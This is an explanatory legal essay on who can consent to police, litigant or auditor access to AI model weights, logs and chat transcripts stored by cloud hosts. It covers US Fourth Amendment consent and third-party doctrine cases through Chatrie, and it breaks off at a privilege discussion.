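# Who may consent to outside access to AI model weights, logs and transcripts held by hosting providers

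## What is stored, who holds it, and what does consent mean?

AI developers and their business customers often store data on other companies' computers. A chatbot's developer may rent computers from a cloud company, and a bank or school that offers the chatbot to its own clients may rent the model and the storage together. Outsiders may ask to see the stored data, including detectives, newspapers suing over copyright, auditors, regulators, and relatives seeking a dead user's conversations. Who may grant them access depends on US constitutional law, the Stored Communications Act (the 1986 federal statute that limits when providers may disclose stored communications), private contracts, and EU and UK data-protection law.

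Consent is valid only if the person giving it has authority to consent, meaning the legal power to permit access in a way that binds everyone else with an interest in the data. Much disclosure also happens without consent, because a judge ordered it or a company decided to make it.

### Weights, logs and transcripts

Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. An outsider who copies them can run the model on other machines without any monitoring its maker attached to it, but learns almost nothing about the people who have used it. Microsoft's Azure documentation describes the models Microsoft hosts as stateless, meaning that they keep neither prompts nor answers. Fine-tuning, which specialises a model through further training, adjusts the weights to fit example prompts and answers that a customer supplies, so a copy of those weights might reveal something about the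 examples. Microsoft makes a fine-tuned model available only to the customer whose data went into it.

Logs are records that systems keep of their own activity. An ordinary log shows who connected, when, from which address, and which model answered. Logs of a training run show how a company built its model, and the log of an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to do things like open files or send messages) can show each step it took for someone. Investigators first use these records to identify the person behind an account. OpenAI classifies an account holder's name, email address, payment information and transaction history as non-content data, meaning data about communications rather than their substance.

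Transcripts are the stored text of what users typed and what the model answered, and they are far more revealing. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) audited 179,057 ChatGPT conversations and found personal health data in 21.31% of them. The conversations came from 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, so the share elsewhere could well differ. The audit also covered ChatGPT's memory, the profile notes that the system keeps about a user between conversations. ChatGPT created over 95% of these entries without an explicit request from the user, and it sometimes turned a passing mention of symptoms into a lasting diagnosis. Someone who reads the memory can therefore find statements about a user that the user never typed. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, the surveillance-law specialist Riana Pfefferkorn points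 out that a chatbot becomes more useful as it draws on more of a user's earlier conversations, but its provider then also keeps a fuller record of that user's life.

Logs and transcripts are often stored in the same file. When 302.ai, which resells access to many companies' models, left a storage area open to the public, the exposed material included over 144,000 chat records. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* reports that these records held the prompts and replies along with the model's name, the cost and the time. The press and the courts tend to call such records "chat logs", usually meaning the conversations.

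### From the patient to the cloud

A patient opens the assistant on her clinic's website. She types that she has felt dizzy since starting a new tablet, and that her brother, who lives with her, has begun drinking again.

The patient is the end user. The clinic is a business customer because it pays for the assistant and gives its patients access. A software firm, the application maker, wrote the assistant, which uses an AI company's model. The firm rents computing from a host, a cloud company that stores other people's data and models and runs the models on its computers. The clinic is a subscriber, or account holder, with the software firm, and the software firm is a subscriber with the host. Where the law treats the AI company and the host alike, as services that hold data for others, both are providers.

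The brother has no account with any provider. Many conversations mention people in his position. *Whistledown* (2025) uses the term "teaspilling" for prompts in which users discuss colleagues, friends, partners or adversaries by name. *IDP-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models protect such people, cites the case of a journalist who pasted other people's WhatsApp messages into a chatbot for help with an article.

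This is who holds what once the patient has pressed enter, in an arrangement of the kind that the large clouds sell:

| Party | Transcript | Logs | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Whatever the assistant lets her see of her own chats | None | None |
| Clinic | The conversation, if the assistant shows it to staff or files it in her record | Which patients used the assistant, and when | None |
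| Software firm | The stored chat history | Time, model and cost of each request | None, or a fine-tuned version for its own use |
| AI company | None | None from this service | Its original copy |
| Host | For some models, everything for up to 30 days; for others, nothing | Records of access to its service | The working copy that answers the patient |
| Brother | None, though the transcript describes him | None | None |

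The AI company's row reflects that it does not receive the patient's words, even though its model produces the answers. On Amazon Bedrock, the service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out other companies' models, a model's maker delivers its software once and AWS copies it into accounts that the maker cannot enter. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the maker therefore has no access to the service's logs or to customers' prompts and answers. Microsoft gives the same assurance about OpenAI's models on Azure. If the software firm had sent the patient's words to the AI company's own service, the AI company would have received them directly and might well have stored them.

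What the host keeps depends on the model and on a setting. Under AWS's *Data retention* rules, a customer can use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and its successors 5.1 and 5.2 only after switching on a mode that lets AWS keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days and have its own staff review them. Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, runs on AWS with no retention. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only the traffic that an automatic classifier flags, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. These arrangements also change quickly. In June 2026 AWS still had a mode under which it could share a customer's data with model makers, and certain models required it. By November AWS had declared that mode obsolete and no longer shared customer data with them. Two patients who typed the same words a few months apart could therefore have left them with different companies because of a setting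 neither patient chose.

The software firm is the party a user is most likely to overlook. Chat & Ask AI, a phone app with more than 50 million users, let people talk to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but stored the conversations in its own database. Fox News' *Millions of AI chat messages exposed in app data leak* reports that the database was badly configured, which gave a security researcher access to roughly 300 million messages from more than 25 million users.

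### Four routes out

Outsiders can get the data with permission, at a provider's discretion, under legal process, or through unauthorized access. These routes raise different legal questions, but public debate often conflates them.

In the simplest case, a user gives permission directly and no provider is involved. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a vandalism investigation in which police had seized a suspect's phone and, by their account, he gave them the passcode and agreed to a search. They found ChatGPT conversations in which he had asked about the consequences of smashing windshields. Changing a setting can also count as permission. When the software firm's administrator switches on the review mode at AWS, AWS treats that as an explicit instruction to keep the inputs and outputs for human review, including the patient's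 words, even though no one asked her.

In discretionary disclosure, the company itself decides whether to share data. In September 2026, according to an arrest report, a woman in Lee County, Florida, told Claude that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office. Anthropic's systems flagged the message, its human reviewers read it, and the company contacted the police, who arrested her on a felony charge. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* quotes the clause in Anthropic's privacy policy that reserves the right to disclose data when the company believes in good faith that disclosure is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm. Police can also ask a company to disclose data voluntarily in an emergency. OpenAI (2026) requires such requests to explain the danger to life and why there is no time for ordinary process, and then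 judges each case. OpenAI received ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in one.

Legal process compels disclosure whether or not anyone agrees. It comes in three main forms:

- A warrant is a judge's authorisation of a search, which in the US ordinarily requires probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime.
- A court order is a judge's direction to hand over specified records, sometimes on a weaker showing than a warrant needs.
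- A subpoena is a formal demand for records or testimony, which a prosecutor, an agency or a lawyer in a civil case can usually send without a judge's prior approval.

For requests from American authorities, OpenAI's policy is to accept any of the three for non-content data and to release content to law enforcement only on a warrant or its equivalent. That content includes "text or files input or output" through its services, according to the company's description quoted in Stanford CIS (2025). Requests are few for a company of that size, but they are increasing. OpenAI counted 224 non-content and 75 content requests from governments in the second half of 2025, and its *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 and 146 for the first half of 2026. The company tells the user before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids that or the circumstances are exceptional. This gives the user time to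 object, but not the power to block disclosure.

Private litigants also use legal process, and on a larger scale. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York upheld an order that OpenAI give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details, to the news organisations and authors suing it for copyright infringement. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that the judge called the users' privacy interests "sincere" and found the safeguards adequate. The order did not require the users' consent.

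The remaining route is access that nobody permitted. The note-taking company Notion used models at Fireworks AI, a host, to answer some of its users' queries and to sort others for usage statistics. In November 2026 Notion confirmed that intruders at Fireworks had obtained transcripts from its AI assistant, although no one had broken into Notion's own systems. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026) explains that most of the records carried no author's name or workspace number, but the text still contained everything people had typed, including any passwords. The same month the security firm Dragos published an experiment in which its researcher HD Moore sent nearly two million requests to AI services, each containing an invented, traceable secret, such as a web address or a login. Techno-Science's *Geheimnisse, die KI anvertraut wurden, von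 Unbekannten ausgenutzt* (2026) reports signs of breaches at three or more hosts. Strangers opened some of the test links days after the request, even where the researchers had chosen an option that promised zero retention. Requests can pass through several resellers on the way to a model, and any of them might have kept a copy, so the experiment does not always show who leaked the secret, but it does show that a promise to store nothing may not hold for every company that handles a request.

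The hardest distinction to draw is between permission and discretion. Anthropic's power to report the Florida user rests on a privacy policy that applied to her. A prosecutor could argue that she had allowed the disclosure in advance, and a defence lawyer could respond that Anthropic alone chose to make it.

### Owning, reading and permitting

In the clinic example, the host owns the machines but not the weights that run on them. The weights belong to the AI company, which cannot get into the accounts where this copy is stored. The patient wrote the words in the transcript, the clinic relies on them for her care, and the software firm keeps them in its account at the host, so each has some claim to own them.

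On Azure, authorised Microsoft employees can read prompts flagged by the abuse-monitoring system, one query at a time and with a manager's approval, but that access does not entitle them to pass the patient's message to her employer. A host may also have legal duties over data it cannot read because the customer keeps the encryption key. Under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, a cloud company that stores patient records for a clinic, or for a clinic's contractor, is a "business associate" with obligations of its own. The law firm Mintz (2016) quotes the health department's guidance that lacking the key "does not exempt" the cloud company from these obligations.

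The right to permit access is a separate matter. For health records, US rules require a contract between the clinic and the software firm, and another between the software firm and the host. According to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the contract sets out which disclosures the company holding the records may make. A host that discloses more than the contract allows is directly liable, unless the law requires the disclosure or the federal privacy rule permits it. The host in the example may therefore own the machine and be able to read the transcript, but still be bound by terms the patient has never seen, in contracts to which her brother is not a party.

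A detective, a lawyer for the patient's former husband, and a safety auditor might each ask for her conversation, the log showing when she had it, or the weights of the model that answered her. Which parties in the chain can consent to each request, and whom does that consent bind?

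## Can a host consent to a government search of its customer's data?

Suppose the detective asks the host for the patient's conversation without getting a warrant. An engineer there could retrieve it from the storage that the software firm rents, and the host's managers might willingly agree. Whether their agreement would make the search lawful depends on the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government. Police ordinarily need a warrant, but they need neither a warrant nor probable cause when someone with authority voluntarily consents to the search. If nobody with authority consented, a defendant whose own privacy the search invaded can ask the court to suppress the evidence (keep it out of the trial).

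### Agreeing on someone else's behalf

In *United States v. Matlock* (1974), police arrested a bank-robbery suspect in the yard of the house where he lived. A woman who said she shared his bedroom let them search it, and they found nearly $5,000 there. The Supreme Court held that a person with "common authority" over a place can consent to a search of it, and that this consent is valid against an absent person who shares the place. The Court based this authority on shared use rather than ownership. People with "joint access or control for most purposes" each accept the risk that another will let someone in.

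A search can also be lawful if police reasonably but mistakenly believe that the person consenting has authority to do so. In *Illinois v. Rodriguez* (1990), a woman used her key to let officers into a Chicago apartment that she called "ours", though she had moved out weeks before. The Court held that she had no common authority, but that the entry would still be lawful if the officers had reasonably believed she lived there. Lower courts have generally read this as excusing mistakes of fact but not of law. A detective who thinks that a cloud company may open any customer's files because it owns the disks has made a mistake of law. If an engineer wrongly told him that the account was the host's own test account, his mistake would be one of fact, and the search might be lawful.

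In *Georgia v. Randolph* (2006), a wife agreed to a search of the family home while her husband stood at the door and refused, and the Supreme Court held that the police could not use her consent against him. The Court limited this rule to an occupant who is physically present and objects. In *Fernandez v. California* (2014), it upheld a search to which a woman had agreed after police arrested her objecting partner and took him away. If courts applied the same requirement of presence to hosted data, almost no user could meet it, because users are not present where their data is stored and would usually not know that anyone had asked to search it. Neither decision deals with a customer who has refused in advance and in writing, as a software firm could in its contract with the host.

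### The landlord, the clerk and the engineer

Two older cases come closer to a host's position, because the person who let the police in had a right to enter but did not live there. In *Chapman v. United States* (1961), a Georgia landlord smelled whisky mash at a house he had rented out and called the police. With his agreement, officers climbed in through a window and found an illegal still. The government argued that a landlord had a common-law right to enter and check for damage, and that he could exercise it through the police. The Court rejected this because the officers had gone in to find a still, not to check for damage.

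In *Stoner v. California* (1964), a hotel's night clerk let officers into the room of a robbery suspect who was out. The Court accepted that a guest expects maids, janitors and repairmen to enter to do their work. But it held that the constitutional right belonged to the guest, and only he, or someone he had authorised to act for him, could give it up.

A host's engineer looks a good deal like the clerk. The Microsoft employee who needs a manager's approval to open one flagged query on Azure does not have "joint access or control for most purposes". Nor does the host use the conversation, whereas the software firm retrieves it whenever the patient comes back. That many customers share one machine does not help the host either. In *Trulock v. Freeh* (2001), a couple shared a computer on which each kept files behind a separate password, and the Fourth Circuit held that the woman could consent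 to a search of the computer but not of the man's protected files. (The circuits are the regional federal appeals courts, and they can disagree until the Supreme Court settles a point.)

The Fourth Circuit applied the hotel-room analogy to cloud storage in *United States v. Lowers* (2026). The government argued that Google's privacy policy reduced users' expectation of privacy by warning that Google might analyse their files for illegal content. The court answered that hotel guests know that housekeeping has a key and may report contraband, yet do not expect the police to enter without a warrant. It added that a landlord cannot consent to a search of a tenant's rooms. But the government's argument was that Lowers had lost his expectation of privacy, and nobody claimed that Google had consented for him. The decision therefore supports the analogy but does not settle the detective's case.

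The analogy is weakest where the host has a contract that allows inspections. The clerk had no such agreement with the guest, but many hosts have one with their customers. In *United States v. Young* (2003), tax agents asked FedEx for packages that turned out to hold cash. FedEx's shipping labels forbade cash and reserved a right to open packages, and the Eleventh Circuit held that the senders therefore had no legitimate expectation of privacy in them. *Can an ISP's Terms of Service Defeat Fourth Amendment Protections?* (Anello and Albert, 2026) identifies an alternative ground in the ruling, which is that the notice authorised FedEx, as a bailee (someone who holds another person's goods), to consent on the senders' behalf. *Young* is the most useful precedent here for a prosecutor who relies on a host's consent, though it concerns parcels, and in *Lowers* the Fourth Circuit found its reasoning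 about privacy unpersuasive.

In *United States v. Blocker* (2026), the Seventh Circuit upheld a finding that a Dropbox customer, Adam Blocker, had himself consented to a search by accepting the company's terms. Dropbox had found child sexual abuse images in files that Blocker was sharing and had sent them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the national clearing house for such reports. Dropbox's terms let it review stored files and disclose information for any of five purposes, including complying with an "appropriate government request". Judge Easterbrook compared Blocker to a householder who tells the police "You may search my house", and whose permission counts even if the police don't promise to search.

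The consent in *Blocker* came from the user, so the court did not need to decide whether Dropbox could consent for him. Dropbox had also looked on its own initiative, and the FBI got a warrant before it searched his account and computers. A detective who asks a host for a customer's data would have to rely on a clause about government requests. The court did not say which of the five purposes covered Dropbox's report. Judge Easterbrook acknowledged that the ruling conflicted with *Lowers* and with decisions of the Second and Sixth Circuits. Justice Barrett gave Blocker until 2 October 2026 to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, according to the docket in *Blocker v. United States* (2026).

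The disagreement is about whether a user's promise to a company can also give the government permission to search. The law professor Orin Kerr (2024) recalls in *Terms of Service and Fourth Amendment Rights* that in 2010 he thought terms of service might be evidence that a user had given the provider power to consent. He has since rejected that view. When the Second Circuit decided its case in 2024, he argued on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that Fourth Amendment rights hold against the government and that private contracts cannot define them, whether the issue is privacy, consent or third-party consent. Judge Easterbrook argues that courts that share Kerr's view ask the wrong question, because consent can be valid without ending all expectation of privacy. A driver who lets an officer open the boot of his car, for example, keeps his privacy against everyone else. That is right about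 the driver, but he gave his consent to an officer, whereas a user who clicks "I agree" is dealing with a company that wants to keep its service clean.

In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court majority held that police conduct a search when they obtain a phone's location history from Google, because people reasonably expect that information to stay private. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but treated the data as Chatrie's own property held by Google, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). If more justices took that view, a host would resemble a warehouse keeper, and its power to let police search a customer's data would depend on what the customer had allowed.

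### What the company has already seen

The police may not need anyone's consent if the company has already looked at the data for its own reasons. The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, and in 1921 the Supreme Court let prosecutors use papers that a private person had stolen. The modern rule comes from *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984). FedEx workers opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder inside a tube, put everything back and called the Drug Enforcement Administration. An agent reopened the parcel without a warrant and tested a trace of the powder. The Court held that reopening the parcel was not a search, because the agent could learn nothing that the workers had not already learned. It allowed the test because the result could show only whether the powder was cocaine.

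Without a warrant, the police may not search further than the private party did. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), parcels of film reached the wrong recipient, who read the explicit labels and held a film up to the light but could not make out the images. FBI agents then watched the films on a projector without a warrant, and the Court ruled that they needed one.

The company must also have acted for itself, not as an instrument or agent of the state. Dropbox told the Seventh Circuit that it had a business interest in keeping abuse images off its service, and the judges thought this motive suggested a private search. A host that opens a customer's conversation because a detective asked it to would have difficulty claiming such a motive, and the police would again need consent from someone with authority to give it.

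Automated scanning makes it harder to say what a company has seen. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google employees had looked at images and classified them as apparent child pornography. Google stored a hash of each one (a short string that identifies a file) and compared it with the hashes of users' uploads. Four of Luke Wilson's email attachments matched, and Google reported them though no employee had opened them. An officer opened all four without a warrant, then described them in detail to get warrants for Wilson's email account and home.

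The Ninth Circuit held that the officer went beyond Google's private search because he learned what the pictures showed, which the match had not revealed. Fourth Amendment rights are personal, so Google's earlier look at another person's copy did not reduce Wilson's privacy in his own file. The court vacated his conviction, although a California appeals court had approved the search of the same four images a year earlier.

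The Second and Fourth Circuits agree with the Ninth. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits require no warrant when a file exactly matches one that an employee has viewed, reasoning that the officer sees only what a private person has already seen. The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2026) concerned a Google video tool that also flags altered copies and clips mixed with innocent material. The judges knew of no court that had applied the private-search rule to an inexact match, and they declined to do so. They assumed that the detective had needed a warrant and upheld the conviction on other grounds.

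A classifier that flags a chat is further from Jacobsen than any of these tools. A hash match identifies a picture that a person once looked at, but a classifier estimates whether newly written text belongs to a category such as threats or self-harm, and no employee has read that text or any copy of it. Even under the approach of the Fifth and Sixth Circuits, the police would not be repeating an earlier reading.

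The best contrary argument comes from Judge Randolph, who wrote separately in Johnson. He compared Google's algorithms to sniffer dogs, which people also train, and considered it constitutionally irrelevant that no human had viewed the files. But the Supreme Court allows dog sniffs because they reveal only the presence of drugs, which nobody has a right to possess. Writing about violence or illness is usually lawful, so an officer who opens a flagged chat will often read lawful private writing, even when the classifier flagged it correctly. Judge Randolph also relied on Google's notice to users and on Congress's special reporting rules for child pornography, which do not cover conversations in general.

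Human review changes the result for the material that the reviewer read. Anthropic's staff read the Florida woman's message before the company called the sheriff's office, so deputies could probably read that message without a warrant. They would probably need one for her other conversations. In Lowers, a Google reviewer had opened 31 of 156 files, and the Fourth Circuit held that a detective who viewed at least three of the others needed a warrant to do so.

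### The patient's conversation

When the Congressional Research Service surveyed the question in May 2026, federal courts had apparently not decided even whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories. The table assumes that the patient has such an expectation. The table covers only the Fourth Amendment, and the Stored Communications Act may forbid a disclosure that the Constitution would allow.

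| What happens | Do the police need a warrant? | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The host opens the conversation at the detective's request | Probably | Analogy with Chapman and Stoner; Young points the other way |
| The software firm agrees to a search of its stored chats | Unclear | Analogy with Matlock |
| The clinic tells the detective what the patient wrote to it | Probably not | Decided cases on people who repeat a confidence, none of them about chatbots |
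| A host employee reads one flagged message and reports it | Not for that message, but probably for the rest | Jacobsen and Lowers, applied to text |
| A classifier flags the conversation and nobody reads it | Probably | Analogy with Wilson; in Johnson the D.C. Circuit left inexact matches open |
| The host lets police copy the model's weights | Unclear | Analogy only |

The software firm has a better claim to common authority than the host, because it stores and retrieves the conversations as part of its daily business. But Matlock's reasoning depends on people knowing that they are sharing. The patient thinks she is writing to her clinic and may never have heard of the firm, so it is hard to say that she accepted the risk that it would let the police in. The clinic's position is different because she addressed her words to it. The Supreme Court has long held that the Fourth Amendment does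 not protect a person who mistakenly trusts a confidant to keep quiet, though health-privacy law may still bind the clinic.

The Blocker decision would do little to help the host show that the patient consented. Judge Easterbrook stressed that Blocker had allowed Dropbox, not Google or T-Mobile, to inspect his files. The software firm agreed to the host's terms, while the patient accepted only the clinic's, if any. On that reasoning, the firm may have consented to an inspection, but the patient was never asked to.

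The long chain of companies could also count against her. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* (2026) describes a panel of privacy lawyers who thought chatbot users should keep their Fourth Amendment protection. They warned that a court might decide otherwise where a service runs through layers of AI agents or outside plug-ins, because so many companies may be able to see the data. Their warning came before *Chatrie*, in which the Court said that people do not share private information with third parties merely by doing ordinary things on their phones.

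The landlord comparison fits weights less well. On a service like Amazon's, the host runs its copy of the model all day in accounts that the model's maker cannot enter. That looks more like control "for most purposes" than an engineer's occasional look at a transcript does. But the host has the copy only on the maker's terms, and Matlock does not address whether someone in control can consent to a search after promising the owner to keep others out.

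A defendant who wins the argument about authority may still fail to keep the evidence out. In Lowers, the Fourth Circuit found a violation but affirmed the conviction because the evidence had come to light months later and through several intervening events. Anello and Albert note that the Second and Sixth Circuits also found violations but admitted the evidence because the government had acted in good faith. Wilson, however, got his conviction vacated. An agent in his case testified that the San Diego task force used to open reported images whether or not the company had looked at them, but now gets a warrant first if the company has not.

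## Does typing something into a chatbot give up the right to object?

The detective could also argue that he needs nobody's consent because the patient lost constitutional protection for her words when she typed them into a system that other companies run. This argument relies on the third-party doctrine, the US rule that a person may lose constitutional protection for information voluntarily given to a third party. If the doctrine covers chatbots, the patient has no Fourth Amendment right for the host or the software firm to waive, and she cannot ask a court to exclude what they handed over.

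### Cheques and dialled numbers

The doctrine comes from two Supreme Court cases about ordinary business records. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), federal agents investigating an illegal whisky business subpoenaed a suspect's banks, which handed over copies of his cheques and deposit slips without telling him. Miller argued that the subpoenas were defective, but the Court held that any defect did not matter because he had no protected interest in the records. He had voluntarily given the information to the banks, whose employees saw it in the ordinary course of business, and had taken the risk that they would pass it on. The Court applied this reasoning even to customers who trust their bank to keep their affairs confidential.

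In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), a phone company recorded the numbers that a robbery suspect dialled from his home, at the request of police who had no warrant. The Court held that he had no protected interest in those numbers, because he had given them to the company to connect his calls. The holding did not extend to the content of phone conversations, which the Court had protected in *Katz v. United States* (1967).

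The phone company in *Smith* agreed to help the police, but it did not consent to a search on the suspect's behalf. Under the third-party doctrine there was no search, so no one needed authority to consent to one. Similarly, a hotel clerk who has no authority to open a guest's room may still show the police the hotel's own register. A company can refuse to cooperate until the police bring legal process, but if it cooperates sooner, its customer has no constitutional ground for complaint.

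### Email and phone locations

The Sixth Circuit refused to extend the doctrine to the content of email in *United States v. Warshak* (2010). Investigators had obtained about 27,000 of a herbal supplement seller's emails from his internet provider, NuVox, without a warrant. The court compared email to letters and phone calls, which also pass through companies that could open or overhear them, and held that the government needs a warrant to make a provider hand over a subscriber's emails. It distinguished *Miller* because that case involved simple business records, while emails can contain anything. It also noted that Miller was dealing with the bank itself, while NuVox only carried messages to someone else.

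NuVox's terms gave it a right of access to subscribers' information to run and protect its service. The court held that the owner still had a reasonable expectation of privacy. It noted that phone companies could lawfully listen to some calls at the time of *Katz*, and it compared subscribers to hotel guests, as the Fourth Circuit later did in *Lowers*. But the court added that the result might be different if a provider announced that it would audit, inspect and monitor its subscribers' messages. A prosecutor could argue that a chatbot company is such a provider, citing Anthropic's review of the Florida woman's message.

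*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) concerned logs that wireless carriers keep for their own use, which show the cell sites each phone connects to. Police investigating robberies of Radio Shack shops got a week of these records for a suspect, Timothy Carpenter, without a warrant. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that this was a search. It considered the records far more revealing than cheques or dialled numbers because they showed where a person had been over time. It also held that phone users do not really share their location with the carrier, since they can hardly take part in modern life without a phone and the phone generates the records automatically. The Court called its decision narrow, left *Miller* and *Smith* in place, and did not say whether police could get less than a week of data without a warrant.

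### Chatrie

On 20 May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Cameras and witnesses had placed him near the church next door, apparently talking on a phone, but the police had no suspect. They got a warrant ordering Google to search its Location History records for phones that had been within 150 metres of the credit union. Those records logged a phone's position about every two minutes. Google gave the police anonymous data on 19 users, then fuller data on nine, and finally the names of three. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery.

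The government argued that the police had never needed the warrant. The Fourth Circuit split seven to seven on whether there had been a search. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held six to three that there had. Justice Kagan, writing for five of the six, found that the reasoning in *Carpenter* applied "as well or better" to Location History. That data placed Chatrie within about 20 metres, while the cell-site records had placed Carpenter within a sector of an eighth of a square mile to four square miles.

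Kagan then considered whose records these were. Most people do not know that cell-site records exist, but Google's users consult their Location History to remember a restaurant or see how far they walked, and they can edit it. She compared it to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which sit on Google's servers but which a user "reasonably views as his own". She said that sharing "in the normal sense" means wanting a third party to see or use the information. Google's users wanted the features on their phones, and Google's possession of the data was only a by-product.

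The government replied that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Location History, which only about a third of account holders had done. Kagan answered that Google prompted people repeatedly and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. The prompt did not explain how precise the records would be or how they might reach the government. Almost everything people do on a smartphone, including sending an email, requires a similar choice, so a rule based on each feature's popularity would leave users and police guessing. She also rejected the argument that two hours of data were too little to count.

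The Court did not decide whether the search was lawful. The Fourth Circuit must now determine whether the warrant rested on probable cause and was specific enough at each of its three steps. It must also reconsider whether prosecutors may use the evidence anyway because the officers relied on the warrant in good faith. Police can still act without a warrant in an emergency.

Justice Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search but would abandon both the third-party doctrine and the reasonable-expectations test. He asked whether the data counted as one of Chatrie's "effects", an eighteenth-century word for personal property. In its agreement, Google called the data "your information", let Chatrie review, edit, export and delete it, and promised to protect it against unauthorised disclosure. Virginia law also treats computer data as property. Gorsuch reasoned that letting Google use the data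 for agreed purposes did not make it Google's, any more than handing car keys to a valet gives away the car.

Justice Alito thought *Miller* decided the case. He argued that Google was not a neutral custodian, because it used the data to sell advertising and told users that it might share their location with law enforcement. Justice Barrett joined that part of his dissent and wrote a short one of her own. She had "no quarrel" with *Carpenter* but thought Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed information about his public movements. In a passage that no other justice joined, Alito complained that the majority had left the third-party doctrine without a clear boundary. He wrote that Google searches, Amazon purchases and Venmo payments still fall "squarely" within the doctrine, though they can reveal as much about a person as location does.

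It is therefore open to dispute how much of the doctrine survives. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, read the majority as asking whether the data is highly sensitive and whether people shared it so that the company could use it. This fairly summarizes Kagan's argument, but her holding covers only phone location, and lower courts could decline to extend it to other data.

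### What people type into a search box

Before *Chatrie*, state supreme courts had disagreed about search queries, the closest thing to chatbot prompts they had ruled on. In *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), Pennsylvania police investigating a rape got a warrant ordering Google to report who had searched for the victim's name or address in the preceding week. Someone had looked up the address hours before the attack, and police traced the search to John Kurtz, a colleague of her husband. The lead opinion, which lacked majority support, applied the third-party doctrine. Under its reasoning, a person who types a query into Google chooses to give it to Google, and can avoid doing so more easily than he can avoid carrying a phone. Other justices upheld the search because they thought the warrant was sound.

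The reasoning in the *Kurtz* lead opinion looks weak after *Chatrie*, where Kagan rejected the government's similar argument that people can live without Location History. Courts that want to follow *Kurtz* can still cite Alito's view that search records remain outside the Fourth Amendment, but that is one justice's reading of an opinion from which he dissented.

In *People v. Seymour* (2023), Denver police were investigating an arson that had killed five members of one family. They had Google identify accounts that had searched for the house's address in the fifteen days before the fire. The Colorado Supreme Court held that the defendant had a reasonable expectation of privacy in his search history under the state's constitution, but it let prosecutors use the evidence because the officers had acted in good faith. It also found that the police had interfered with his possession of the history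 by copying it. Gorsuch cited that finding in *Chatrie* as evidence that the law treats digital records as property. The privacy ruling does not bind courts elsewhere because it rests on Colorado's constitution.

### Chats

Under Kagan's reasoning, people who use a chatbot from home have a good case. Their conversations can reveal more than a map of their movements, because they include what people think and fear as well as where they went. Users return to old chats as they would to a notebook, and can usually delete them. Under Gorsuch's approach, users would cite the same rights to edit, export and delete that he listed for Chatrie, so the company's contract would matter more. The National Law Review's *Chatrie + the Shrinking Third-Party Doctrine* (2026) therefore advises companies that hold customer data to expect their terms and privacy policies to affect what the Constitution protects.

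A chatbot company does more than store or carry messages, because the user writes to its system and the system answers. In the terms of *Warshak*, the company is the recipient, which makes it look more like the bank in *Miller* than like the email provider NuVox. It may also use the conversation to train later models, much as Google used Location History to improve its apps and sell advertising.

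Those facts did not persuade the majority in *Chatrie*, however. Google received the location data, processed it and profited from it, but the Court still held that users had not truly shared it. A person who asks a chatbot about a rash wants an answer and does not normally expect an employee to read the question, so using a chatbot seems more like using Location History than using a bank. The ruling's reach is uncertain because Kagan wrote throughout about what people do on phones, and Gorsuch asked whether she meant to exempt anything people share through a smartphone app. It would be strange if the same prompt lost its protection when typed on a laptop, but no holding rules that out.

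*Chatrie* does not stop the clinic from telling the police what the patient wrote, since she addressed her message to the clinic. The decision helps her most against the software firm and the host, which have her message only because of how the clinic set up its website.

Police can more easily get the time of a user's session and the IP address she connected from, because these resemble the dialled numbers in *Smith*. A log of all her visits to the assistant over several years would be harder to classify. The phone carrier in *Carpenter* also held only connection records, but the Court protected them because of what they revealed together.

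Before *Chatrie*, Levenson (2026) reported for CNN in *How ChatGPT conversations became ‘a treasure trove’ of evidence in criminal investigations* that several legal experts saw no expectation of privacy in AI chat apps. One Texas lawyer said that her firm treats anything typed into ChatGPT as potentially "discoverable", meaning that an opponent in a lawsuit could obtain it. That is sensible advice to clients, but material that can be used as evidence may still be protected from a warrantless search. Police need a warrant to open a locked desk, for example, even if the diary inside could be evidence.

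### Privilege is a different protection

The case people cite most often against chatbot users concerns privilege, the right to keep certain communications out of evidence. In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled on 31 documents recording Heppner's exchanges with Claude. Prosecutors accuse Heppner, a former company executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After he learned that he was a target of the investigation, he used Claude to work out possible defences, without any suggestion from his lawyers, and later shared the results with them. FBI agents found the documents when they searched his home.

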